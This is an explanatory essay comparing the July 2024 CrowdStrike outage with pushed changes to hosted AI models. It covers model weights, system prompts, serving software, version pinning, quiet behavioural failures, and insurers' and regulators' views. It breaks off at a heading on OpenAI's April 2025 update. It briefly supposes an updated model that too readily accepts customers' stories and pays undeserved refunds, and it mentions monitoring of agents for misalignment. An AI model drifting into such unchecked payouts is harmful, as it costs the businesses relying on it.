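# Pushed AI model updates compared with the July 2024 CrowdStrike update

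## The July 2024 outage and how AI changes reach their users

A pushed update is a change that a supplier makes centrally and that takes effect without customers installing or approving it. Much software is updated this way because suppliers can fix a flaw or respond to a new threat for every customer within minutes, but a mistake can spread just as fast. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American company that sells security software to large organisations, pushed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and shops closed.

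AI companies push updates too. A provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells or gives access to it. It usually keeps the model on computers it controls, and people and programs reach the model over the internet. The provider can change the model, or the software around it, at any time. Many applications and agents rely on each of the leading models. Agents are AI systems that take actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, as well as producing text. A dependent system is any application or agent whose behaviour relies on a provider's model. A bad change to a popular model might do to its dependent systems roughly what CrowdStrike's update did to Windows machines, depending on the details of both cases.

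### The outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called the sensor on each of a customer's computers. The sensor monitors what is running and blocks what looks like an attack. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, testified at a September 2024 hearing that in April 2024 the company protected 298 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

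CrowdStrike could change what the sensor did by releasing a new version of the software or by sending a content update, which is data specifying what the installed software should look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a new version went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates went out separately, through a much simpler process. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that CrowdStrike sent 10 to 12 content updates every day to all customers "in one session", and that it had not treated them as code because they held only configuration information. Customers that stayed two versions behind still received each day's content updates at the same time as everyone else.

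The flaw behind the outage dated from almost five months before the update that exposed it. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added the ability to inspect named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another and which attackers also use. Detection rules for named pipes had to follow a template. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template defined 21 input fields, but the sensor code supplied the rules with values for only 20.

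Nothing broke at first, because the twelve automated test cases and the four rules that CrowdStrike released between 5 March and 24 April all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike lists these successes among its reasons for trusting the next release, but in hindsight they were weak evidence because none of them required the software to read that field.

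On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules. Its *Technical Details* (2024), published the following day, describes an update aimed at newly observed named pipes used by attackers' remote-control tools. One of the rules required a specific match in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's checking program compared the rules with the template's definition, found 21 fields in both, and passed them. On customers' machines, the sensor then tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. The sensor code had no check to prevent this, so it read past the end of the list into memory that held something else or nothing at all, an error known as an out-of-bounds read, and Windows crashed.

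Most of this account comes from CrowdStrike, the company at fault, but Microsoft also examined the crash reports independently. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirms an out-of-bounds read in CrowdStrike's driver and shows that the driver had the suspect file open. Microsoft did not trace how the file led to the bad read, so the evidence for the mismatch between 21 and 20 is CrowdStrike's own analysis.

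If an ordinary program had made this error, Windows would have closed it and kept running. But the sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and which every other program depends on. Microsoft says kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". When it fails, the whole machine stops and shows a blue error screen. Microsoft also explains why security companies accept this risk. In the kernel, their software can see activity across the entire system and start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs do. It is also hard for an intruder with administrator rights to switch off.

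CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. It did not affect Macs, Linux computers, or machines that were offline for that entire period. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), a statement of 20 July, estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines, and attributes the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's popularity among enterprises that run critical services. At the congressional hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an estimate from the insurance company Parametrix that the incident hit a quarter of the Fortune 500 and cost $5.4 billion; he also mentioned disrupted 9-1-1 emergency systems. The damage depended more on what the affected machines were doing than on their share of all Windows machines. The outage was a common shock, a single event that affects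 many systems at once because they share a component.

Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it but did little for those that had already crashed. A computer had to be running and online to download the corrected file, and an affected computer would load the faulty file early in each restart and crash again, often before it could connect. Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints* calls this "a continual restarting state" and says the remedy is to start the machine in safe mode, a pared-down form of Windows, delete the faulty file from CrowdStrike's folder, and restart. If the disk was encrypted, this might also require a recovery key. Some machines managed to download the corrected file after several restarts, and CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) recommends plugging them into a wired network before trying this, because a cable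 connects sooner than Wi-Fi.

Repairing the damage from a 78-minute exposure took days. CrowdStrike introduced automated recovery methods on 22 July. By the afternoon of 24 July, Pacific time, more than 97 percent of Windows sensors were online compared with the week before, and by 29 July about 99 percent were, within the normal weekly variation. These figures are averages over all customers, and Representative Mike Ezell of Mississippi said at the hearing that in rural areas it could take days just to get the right technician to the site.

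CrowdStrike has since moved content updates to a staged rollout, releasing a change to a small share of users first and widening the release only if nothing goes wrong. Customers can now also delay or refuse content updates. Meyers acknowledged to the House Committee on Homeland Security that a machine goes without the latest information about threats while it waits. Sending every update to everyone at once was dangerous, but it got that information to customers sooner.

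### What happens when an application calls a hosted model

Suppose that a retailer runs a program that answers customers' complaints and can issue refunds. The program does not contain a language model, so it sends a request to a provider each time a complaint arrives. The request names a model and includes a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the user's words and shape everything the model does. They might set the tone of the replies and cap refunds at fifty dollars. The request also includes the customer's message, any earlier messages, a list of the tools that the model may use, and some settings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a model released in September 2026, a request to that model can contain text and images, specify one of five levels of reasoning effort, and offer tools ranging from web search to operating a computer.

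The request travels over the internet to the provider's servers, where software checks the retailer's account, works out which stored model the name refers to, and passes the request to a machine with spare capacity. The machine splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number, and turns any images into numbers too. It then uses these numbers and the model's weights, the billions of values fixed by training, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

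That answer may be a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool, for example to look up an order. If the model requests a tool, the retailer's program (or, for some tools, the provider's servers) carries out the lookup and returns the result, and the model continues from there. An agent can repeat this loop many times before it finishes a job. The retailer's program then acts on the final output by sending the email or paying the refund.

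A hosted model stays with the provider. CrowdStrike had to deliver a file to every computer, but a provider can change a hosted model without delivering anything, and the next request gets the new behaviour. The provider can make such a change in four places.

**Model weights.** A provider can train a model further and release the new weights under the same name. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May that it was updating GPT-5.5 Instant, without renaming it, in both ChatGPT and the API, the interface through which other companies' programs call its models. New weights can change anything about a model, including what it knows, how it phrases things, and how readily it agrees with a customer or uses the refund tool. Engineers cannot see what changed by comparing the weights, as they might with two versions of a document, so they have to test the model.

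**System prompt.** Changing the system prompt takes a text editor and no training, and the effect can be large relative to the size of the edit. Of the four, it most resembles a CrowdStrike content update because it is short, quick to change and easy to think of as less than code. How far an edit directly reaches depends on who wrote the prompt. The provider writes it for its own chat product, while a developer who calls a model through an API normally supplies one, as the retailer did above. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) for developers lists no system-prompt change from June to early November 2026, though such a change would not be expected in a log for people who write their own prompts.

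**Other product-layer settings.** The product layer is the software around a model, including its system prompt, default settings and memory handling. Defaults matter because most customers never change them. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI changed how compaction works in its Agents API, a service for building agents. Compaction condenses a long working history so that it still fits within what the model can read at once. It now runs in the background unless the developer turns that option off, and OpenAI warned that this might increase the number of tokens used. On 29 May, OpenAI had extended how long it keeps processed prompts for reuse, to 24 hours by default for most organisations. That change affects cost and data handling more than what the model writes. The product layer can also contain controls that interrupt the model. For example, GPT-6 Astra came with monitoring that checks agents'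 work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review.

**Serving software and hardware.** A provider can change the software and hardware that run a model without changing its weights. Such changes can involve the code that turns text and images into numbers, the code that picks each token, the precision of the arithmetic, or the chips. An error in any of these can make a good model give bad answers. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug, apparently in this layer, that had made two of its models worse at understanding images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

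### Pinned versions and floating names

Customers have some control over which weights they get, through the model name they put in the request. A floating name is one that the provider can point to a newer version without the customer doing anything. OpenAI updated the model behind one such name, "chat-latest", on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, each time recommending other models for production use. Google Cloud offers an alias for its Gemini models that moves automatically to each new stable version. A pinned version is one that the customer specifies and the provider promises not to change until it is retired. Pinned versions have usually carried a date in the name, but a date is no longer a reliable guide. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns of a common misconception about this. The name "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the newest dated version of that model, but "claude-sonnet-4-6",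 which also has no date, is a fixed version whose weights and configuration Anthropic does not update. OpenAI promises in *Deprecations* to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. Pinned versions still run on the provider's serving software, which may limit how much protection a pin gives.

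### Crash failures and behavioural failures

CrowdStrike's update caused a crash failure, in which the system stops and the fault is visible at once, here as a blue screen that anyone could notice without running tests. AI services can also fail this way. For example, when a model is temporarily overloaded, OpenAI returns a specific error code, and a developer can write the retailer's program to recognise that code, wait and try again.

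In a behavioural failure, the system keeps running but its outputs or actions get worse. For example, a change might make the model slightly too likely to accept a customer's story. Requests still succeed and replies are still fluent and correctly formatted, but the program pays refunds it should have declined. These bad decisions produce no error code, so someone has to compare the decisions with what they should have been. The outage was not a failure of this kind, although a change in any of the four places could cause one.

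The comparison therefore has to consider, one by one, which features of the July 2024 outage carry over to a change in a hosted model's weights, system prompt, product-layer settings or serving software. In that outage, one supplier sent a change to all its customers at once, outside the staged process it used for its software, after tests that had missed the one field that caused the crash. The faulty code ran in the kernel, the machines stopped visibly, and many of them had to be repaired one at a time.

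## The case that a faulty AI update would repeat the outage or do worse

Some people took the outage as a preview of what could go wrong with AI. Peter Bassill, whose company sells an AI security product, wrote later in 2024 that the reach of a bad AI update would be "at least the same as a content-update going wrong". He was writing about AI in security software, where a model decides whether activity on a network is an attack. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the comparison more widely, describing the outage as a glimpse of AI-related crises that would move fast, cross borders and involve critical infrastructure.

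Neither sets the argument out formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. One supplier provides a component that many organisations use.
2. Those organisations trust the component with enough access to do serious damage if it goes wrong.
3. The supplier can change the component for everyone at once, without customers testing or approving the change.
4. Many systems, some of them important, depend on the component working properly.
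5. Competition or security threats push the supplier to release changes before it has tested them fully.
6. So a faulty change will at some point reach many dependent systems at once and do as much damage as the July 2024 update, or more.

The five premises describe CrowdStrike in July 2024 fairly well. Some are also true of hosted AI today, while others are true of some AI systems and only predictions about the rest.

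### Which premises already hold for AI

There is good evidence that many systems depend on a few suppliers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a research review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. It reports that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it.

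They also write that a general-purpose model ends up in so many kinds of product that its developer struggles to identify them all, let alone test for them before release. CrowdStrike had less of this problem because it knew that its rules would run inside its own sensor. Fixing a model after release is also hard, they write, because the fix disrupts whatever has come to rely on the model.

A fault can spread to many applications without setting off further failures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes common-mode failure from propagation through dependencies, and both occurred in July 2024. Millions of computers failed because they shared a faulty file (common-mode failure), and flights then stopped because airlines needed those computers (propagation). A faulty model could easily cause a common-mode failure, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model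 Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats a bad model update as a common shock whose cost does not diversify across agents that share the model. But the retailer's program might pay out too many refunds for a day without causing anything else to fail.

Providers release changes to hosted models centrally, at least for the parts that a customer cannot pin. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives a small example. In September 2024, Anthropic added two sentences to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt about supposed news from after the model's cutoff date. Claude was never to call such news unverified or a rumour, and was just to mention the cutoff date. The instruction applied to Claude's answers to everyone who used Anthropic's own chat product.

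Large organisations usually review changes to their own systems, but *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for monitoring agents, points out that a provider's release does not trigger this review, because the organisation has changed nothing. It proposes suspending each affected agent until it passes its checks again. That would be safe, but it would interrupt work at every new version, and it depends on the customer learning that the model has changed.

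The premise about access fits AI models less well. CrowdStrike's sensor ran in the kernel of every Windows machine that had it, whereas a model's access varies from customer to customer. At one company it may only draft text for a person to check, while at another it may issue refunds or run code. In *On the CrowdStrike Incident*, a blog post from the days after the outage, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that such limits will not last. He expects people to give AI systems root access, meaning full control of a machine, and to stop supervising them, because caution is annoying and expensive and less cautious competitors would take the market. Agents have become common since then, which gives his prediction some support. But his argument is about incentives, so it is not evidence of how many agents already have enough access to do serious harm.

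### The pressure to release quickly

Raghavan and Schneier (2024) argue in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* that suppliers have economic reasons to take these risks. In their view, a company providing computing infrastructure does best in the short term by embedding itself deeply in its customers' networks and running as leanly as it can. Backup systems and slow, careful releases cost money and bring in nothing while everything works. When something breaks, the supplier bears only a fraction of the cost, because its share price recovers, regulators impose minor penalties, lawsuits settle and insurance absorbs some of the loss. Customers make a similar calculation, so many had no backup either.

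Their example is the staged rollout that CrowdStrike skipped. They say the update would not have been a major failure if CrowdStrike had sent it to 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone. But engineers would have had to monitor each stage, which can take months for complex and critical software. They think an executive who looks at the market incentives will correctly decide to risk skipping the stages.

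Their account probably understates the security reason for hurrying, since data about a new attack would be little use months later. CrowdStrike also adopted staged rollout after the outage, so a supplier's incentives can change, although it took a failure that cost billions of dollars.

Raghavan and Schneier do not discuss AI, but Bengio and colleagues describe similar incentives among AI companies. A developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Behavioural failures could easily be all three. CrowdStrike's customers soon knew whose update had crashed their computers, but a retailer might never connect excess refunds to a change in a model, in which case the provider would pay nothing for the loss.

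A run of outages in November 2026 suggests that the pressure for speed persists. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that within about a week, Microsoft 365 went down, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, JPMorgan Chase's customers faced delayed transactions, and the National Security Agency lost an internal network for classified messages. Reuters' *Patching in the AI age* (2026) reported that the causes remained unclear, but that cybersecurity experts and US officials thought hurried security fixes were likely a major factor.

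AI tools have made flaws much faster and cheaper to find, and attackers have them too. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency fixes go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing, and change kernels and other components that everything else depends on. Much of that description also fits the July 2024 CrowdStrike update.

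The link to hurried fixes is stronger for some of these outages than for others. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, connected the NSA's outage to fixes for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team blamed botched patches for that outage and for the banks' troubles. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a newspaper report, based on three unnamed people, that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress much the same.

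The companies' public explanations fit this account less well. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Microsoft partly blamed a latent defect in a network fix it had begun deploying over the summer. That is not an obvious case of haste, though the defect does resemble CrowdStrike's long-dormant flaw. The Trump administration also said it had no indication that the outages were linked, so they do not appear to share a common cause.

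Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, says he routinely let patches "bake in" when he was chief information officer of Chicago and later chief technology officer of a hedge fund. He waited while other organisations found out whether a fix broke anything. Customers who did this were in effect running their own staged rollout. He says they can no longer afford to wait, because attackers start exploiting newly announced flaws within days. Many fixes could probably have waited if anyone had known which ones. Reuters reported that, of the 100,000 vulnerabilities researchers and companies disclosed in 2026, the security firm VulnCheck knew of attacks using 1,363. A customer who calls a model by a floating name gives up in advance the chance to delay an update.

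All of this concerns conventional software, and Microsoft said that AI and agents did not cause its outage. The November reporting is therefore evidence that organisations under pressure still install changes before testing them fully, more than two years after the CrowdStrike outage showed how much damage that can do. It does not show whether AI providers cut their own tests short. Bengio and colleagues describe competition that gives a reason to expect this, but they do not measure how often it happens.

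### Planning for careless suppliers

Mowshowitz argues against relying on AI companies to take care, even though they know how much depends on their models. CrowdStrike was a security company with deep access to its customers' machines, and it still sent the update to everyone at once. He says an AI safety plan has to allow for so little caution. It also has to allow for CrowdStrike's shares falling only 11 percent on the day, which he takes to mean that the company will probably keep most of its access. A plan "must also be designed anticipating the stupidest failures", he says, because those will probably come first.

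He goes on to imagine an AI system that writes faulty code. No person catches the fault, and nobody runs the usual tests or tries the code on a few machines first. This is a little different from a pushed model update, but the point about skipped precautions applies just as well to a new system prompt or a new set of weights.

Some of his details are now out of date. The bug was an out-of-bounds read, not a null pointer (a reference to an empty memory address) as he thought. It also got past the tests CrowdStrike ran, though he thought standard tests would have caught it. The charge of carelessness still holds, but more narrowly, because CrowdStrike skipped the staged process it already used for its software.

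CrowdStrike's carelessness shows that even a supplier with great responsibilities may fail to take standard precautions, so a safety plan that assumes otherwise is unreliable. This one case is much weaker evidence of how often AI providers will fail to take them. Nearly all of CrowdStrike's own daily content updates had passed without anyone outside the industry noticing. But a low failure rate is little comfort to a planner if a single failure could do great harm.

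### Why the AI version might be worse

Bassill argues that an AI version of the CrowdStrike outage would be worse than the original because the model makes judgements, its reasoning is opaque, and the customer cannot return to the previous model.

He has a commercial interest in all three. His post also promotes EmilyAI, his company's product, which runs on a server at the customer's site. He says it tests a candidate model on the same live traffic as the current one and compares their verdicts before switching. He says it also keeps hours of recent traffic to rerun through older models, and can restore an earlier model with a single command. He was unlikely to list problems that his own product shared, but his reasons still deserve an answer on their merits.

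A conventional security program looks for known patterns, whereas a model classifies activity as an attack or not, and an update may change its verdict on the same activity. Bassill thinks this is harder to notice than broken detection because there is "no clean baseline to compare against". *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025), which describes a system for guarding language models against attacks and cites the CrowdStrike outage as a warning, supports part of this. It says machine-learning detectors need extra validation when they change because an update can shift their results unexpectedly. But the example of EmilyAI suggests that a baseline is possible. Anyone who saves yesterday's inputs and verdicts can run the same inputs through the new model and compare the verdicts. So the lack of a baseline has more to do with how companies operate these products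 than with the models.

He estimates that engineers can debug a conventional detector in minutes, but need hours or sometimes days for a language model that gives different verdicts after an update, and often cannot fully explain what changed. He offers no data for these times, but Bengio and colleagues support the underlying point, reporting that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output. This opacity may hinder explanation more than repair, because a supplier can withdraw a bad change without understanding it. CrowdStrike withdrew its update well before it published its full technical analysis. Opacity does more harm when nobody can tell whether the update caused the problem.

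The claim about yesterday's model is the weakest contrast with CrowdStrike. Bassill says that content updates allow staged release and pinning "in principle", but CrowdStrike's customers had neither for content updates on 19 July, while providers of hosted models now offer pinned versions, with limits. His contrast is stronger when applied to what customers can do after a failure, because CrowdStrike's customers could delete the faulty file themselves, whereas nobody outside the provider can undo a change to a hosted model.

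Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion also depends on predictions that a faulty change will get past the provider's tests, reach a large share of the dependent systems before anyone stops it, and do harm through whatever access those systems have. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI, and said that these risks are hard to assess without reliable ways to predict how failures spread between connected systems.

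## The case that the outage is a poor guide

The comparison with CrowdStrike could mislead in two ways. A faulty AI change might do less damage than the July 2024 update, because fewer systems would fail together and the provider could fix the fault from its own servers. It might instead do a different kind of damage, which people preparing for another outage would not notice. Both objections are developed most fully by people who work on insurance and financial regulation, where a single mistake that hits many companies at once is a standard worry.

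### Why fewer systems might fail together

An insurer can pay for a fire at one factory with premiums from thousands of factories that did not burn. This stops working if one cause damages a large share of its customers in the same week, which insurers call accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) surveys possible sources of this risk in AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has its own insurance product and safety standard for agents, so the company benefits if businesses think the risks are serious but insurable. The other contributors include staff of insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they do not necessarily endorse every claim.

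They list sources of risk that include cloud companies, widely used AI tools, court rulings that change who is liable, weaknesses that all models share, unexpected behaviour when many agents interact, and dependence on a few model providers. By their figures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold about 80 percent of the market, and a flaw that one of them accidentally introduced could quickly reach every application built on its API. They agree on these points with people who expect a repeat of July 2024, but they also name two things that limit the damage from any single provider.

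Each provider runs several families of models, such as small fast ones and slower ones that reason at length, and these tend to fail in different ways. A bad change to one family's weights need not affect customers who use another. This separation gives less protection against faults outside the weights. Several families may run on the same serving software, and an image-encoding bug that OpenAI fixed in September 2026 had affected two models.

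The other difference is that most application developers keep what the insurers call hot backups, meaning a second provider that can take over straight away. A Windows machine that crashed in July 2024 had nothing comparable to switch to. This would matter a lot if true, but Trout and colleagues give no figure or source for "most". They also write that today's failover arrangements mainly help individual organisations manage load. Such arrangements may not help when a model starts making bad decisions.

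They also argue that AI companies rebuild large parts of their technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to do harm than a toxic substance that leads to lawsuits long after people were exposed to it. They say this about weaknesses common to all models, but it applies to faulty updates too. CrowdStrike's flaw lay dormant for months, and a company that rewrote its code more often might have removed it by accident. But replacement every few months is too slow to help with a fault that does its damage in an afternoon. Each replacement is also another pushed update that could introduce a new flaw.

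Overall, they judge that accumulation risk from AI is "currently low or manageable through exclusions". An exclusion is a clause under which the insurer does not pay for a certain kind of loss, so the risk becomes manageable for the insurer but stays with the customer. Their other reason, which is more relevant here, is that most AI deployments are still narrow and the market is young, so one failure is unlikely to spread across a large set of insured companies. They expect this to change quickly as businesses come to depend on a few providers and give agents higher-stakes work.

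### Undoing a change from the provider's side

The biggest difference from the CrowdStrike outage may be the repair. Withdrawing the faulty file did little for machines that had already crashed, whereas a provider can restore the previous version of a hosted model without having to access customers' machines.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a company can do if a model turns out to be dangerous after release. Because the company controls access, it can block particular users, limit how many outputs they get, switch off features, forbid certain uses, or withdraw the model. In one scenario, people use a model's agents to destabilise a small country, and the company cuts the number of requests per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. The paper is concerned with catastrophic misuse more than everyday errors such as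 wrong refunds, but the same control would let a provider reverse a faulty change, or reverse it first for the customers who most need it.

A central fix can also help customers who never knew they had a problem. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) similarly argues that when insurers share a model and the provider corrects a defect, every insurer that adopts the corrected version benefits.

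This advantage covers only models that stay with the provider. In Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* (2025), Matthew Berninger, a cyber analyst at Marsh McLennan, compares a hosted model to a store. If it closes for a while, you can't get what you need. Downloading a model with a bug in it, he said, brings the bug into your house. CrowdStrike's update was on customers' own machines, which is why the repair took so long. The comparison leaves out the case where a hosted model stays available but produces bad output, like a store that stays open and sells bad goods.

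A provider may also hesitate to act. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to worry about lost revenue, reputation and lawsuits, and note that customers may by then depend on what the company wants to remove. Automated systems can also fail faster than people can respond. A rollback disrupts customers less than a withdrawal because they keep a working model, but someone has to know that the newer version is at fault.

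### Insurers disagree about the scale

Some specialists in estimating large losses have thought that AI was not yet important enough to cause a CrowdStrike-sized event. In the talk that Actuarial Review covered, staff of Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, and its parent company, Marsh McLennan, argued that AI alone did not create the kind of single point of failure that worries catastrophe modellers. Rich McCauley of Guy Carpenter said that two modelling firms, CyberCube and Cyence, agreed. In their view, AI was not used widely enough, and did not affect companies' revenue enough, to cause such an event.

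Guy Carpenter's *Assessing the Current Landscape in AI Risk Quantification* (March 2026) makes much the same argument. It says businesses still used AI mainly to stand out, learn things and save effort, so an interruption would not necessarily lead to large claims from many of them at once. But this argument covers only interruptions. A company that can do without a tool for a day can still lose money if the tool keeps running and makes mistakes.

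CyberCube now sounds less relaxed than it did in 2025. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum (2026) write in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube report, that thousands of organisations depend on a handful of models, and that one "bad update" can spread across many companies at once. They do not estimate the losses, which they say is hard because someone scanning a company's network from outside can tell that it uses Claude but cannot easily tell what for. This missing information also weakens the confident 2025 view that the footprint is small, since it is hard to judge the footprint without knowing what companies use the models to do.

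*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) gives the gloomiest assessment. It compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and finds no product that publicly offers to cover losses accumulating across many insured companies after a model provider fails. Reinsurers can handle a hurricane partly because its physical intensity roughly indicates the losses, but a model that gets worse at a certain kind of request has "no obvious severity scale". A premium high enough to cover the worst case would also exceed what customers would plausibly pay. The insurance market therefore offers little reassurance that the worst case is small, though this does not mean that the worst case is likely.

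### Why the outage may direct attention to the wrong failure

The other objection is that many systems could be affected but probably wouldn't stop. Shelby (2026) makes this case for British financial firms in *The AI Resilience Gap*. He distinguishes rules on whether an AI system is safe, fair and well documented, such as the EU's AI Act, from rules on whether a service can keep going when something breaks. A bank could satisfy every rule of the first kind and still have a crucial service that depends on one outside model, with no practised way of running without it.

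Operational resilience rules require a firm to identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption the firm could accept. For a payments service, that might be a certain number of hours offline. A firm could easily have compared the CrowdStrike outage with such a limit, because it could time how long its machines were down.

Shelby argues that AI usually suffers behavioural failures instead, because either the provider has changed the model or the customers have changed. Engineers who run large networks of computers use the term "grey failure" for something similar, where a component is neither working properly nor clearly broken. Shelby thinks this is the normal case with AI.

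His example is a model used to decide who gets credit. The firm starts serving a new type of customer, and the model, which worked for the old ones, gradually starts to score the new ones wrongly. It still scores every application within its time limit, so every measure of availability looks healthy, and with no downtime the firm never breaches its downtime limit. The errors in this example come from a change in the customers rather than the model, but a pushed update could produce the same result overnight.

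If he is right, the outage also encourages too much confidence in staged rollout. The stages that Raghavan and Schneier recommend would probably have caught CrowdStrike's update, because the first machines to receive it would have crashed. But a change that makes a model slightly too generous with refunds could pass through every stage unnoticed, because staged rollout helps only if someone checks for the right problem at each stage.

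Shelby gives no count of how often AI systems degrade compared with how often they stop, so "usually" is a judgement. AI systems do stop, and Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* describes incidents at four AI vendors on 3 September 2026. A count of known incidents would not show which happens more often, because people record outages more reliably than failures they haven't noticed.

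### Setting limits on wrong answers

Shelby proposes that firms set tolerances for correctness as well as availability. A firm would decide in advance how wrong a service can get before it counts as failed. It would then watch for changes in the inputs, test the system regularly on cases with known answers, and switch to a fallback when errors exceed that limit.

The retailer could test its refund program on 500 old complaints for which staff have agreed on the right decision. Suppose the program normally gets 2 percent of them wrong, and the retailer sets the limit at 5 percent. If a change raised the error rate to 6 percent, it would trip the limit and complaints would go to human staff. A change that raised the rate to only 3 percent would stay under the limit, yet cause 100 extra mistakes a day at 10,000 complaints a day. A tighter limit would catch this smaller change but cause more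 false alarms, since a model can answer the same complaint differently on different days.

British rules already allow firms to adopt Shelby's proposal. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises British banks and insurers, and under *Impact tolerances* in its rulebook, a tolerance includes a length of time "in addition to any other relevant metrics". Shelby's criticism therefore applies more to firms that measure only downtime than to the rules themselves.

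He thinks gradual decline is harder to monitor in models that firms reach over the internet, because firms cannot look inside them and the version may change without notice. Firms can still run tests with known answers. But a retailer that doesn't know when the model changes has to run the tests all the time, and they will miss any kind of mistake they don't cover, as CrowdStrike's tests did.

Shelby also says that a fallback does not count if it exists only on paper, without the staff or practice to use it. He imagines a firm whose AI assistant answers customers while a staffed contact centre stands ready to take over. The arrangement is sound until someone notices how little the contact centre does and cuts its staff. In another of his examples, a firm replaces its fixed rules for flagging suspicious payments with a model and scraps the old system, so it has nothing to return to if the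 model declines.

### Where the two objections conflict

The case for milder damage relies heavily on somebody noticing the problem. A program would normally switch to its backup provider when requests fail or take too long, and a provider reverses a change once it learns the change was bad. Undeserved refunds trigger neither response, however easy the rollback would be.

In the example above, suppose each of the 100 extra daily mistakes is an undeserved refund of $50. The retailer loses $5,000 a day, or $105,000 if nobody notices for three weeks. If the model had instead stopped completely for two hours, about 830 complaints would have waited, and the retailer could have answered most of them later. The mistaken refunds are much worse for this retailer than the stoppage would have been, even though they would never make the news. For a hospital that needs an answer at once, the two-hour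 stoppage could easily be worse.

Parts of the first objection hold even if nobody detects the fault. A faulty update to one model family doesn't affect customers who use another. Routine replacement might also remove an undiscovered fault, although the next version could inherit it, and a customer who had pinned the faulty version would keep it. But quick repair, the sharpest contrast with July 2024, helps most when the failure is obvious. Both objections can be right, because crashes could do less harm than CrowdStrike's did while behavioural failures last longer.

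### Four questions of fact

Some people expect a repeat of the outage, some expect something milder, and some expect a different kind of failure. They disagree about four things that evidence could help settle.

The two groups disagree about how many dependent systems one change would reach at once. The first group points to the few providers that everyone uses, while the second expects a change to stay within one model family. Shelby is closer to the first group here, and thinks that firms share dependencies no single firm can see. The figure of 80 percent for three providers does not settle this, because it describes market share. Trout and colleagues themselves say that nobody systematically tracks what percentage of deployed agents rely on those three.

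The milder view is most convincing if the fault would be noticed within minutes or hours, while Shelby's worry is greatest if it would go unnoticed for weeks. People who expect a repeat mostly have an obvious failure in mind, though Bassill also feared changes in judgement that customers would struggle to spot.

Rolling back a hosted model leaves no crashed machines to repair, but the faulty version may already have made payments, deleted files or left a long list of decisions to recheck. Some insurance researchers think losses from computer failures have a lower ceiling than losses from other disasters because people can usually reverse the failures. Actuarial Review reports that Jess Fung, Guy Carpenter's head of cyber analytics, doubted how far this holds for language models.

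The milder view assumes that using several models or providers would help, and Shelby also wants firms to be able to replace one provider with another. But *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* points out that buying from several vendors does not spread the risk of a model they all share, and Info-Tech Research Group warns that alternatives help only if they fail independently.

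## Faulty changes that AI providers pushed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI have provided some evidence on these disputes. Since April 2025, all three have published explanations of changes that made their models behave worse. The faults occurred in all four places where a provider can change a hosted model, from the weights to the serving software, and the models kept answering in every case.

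### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

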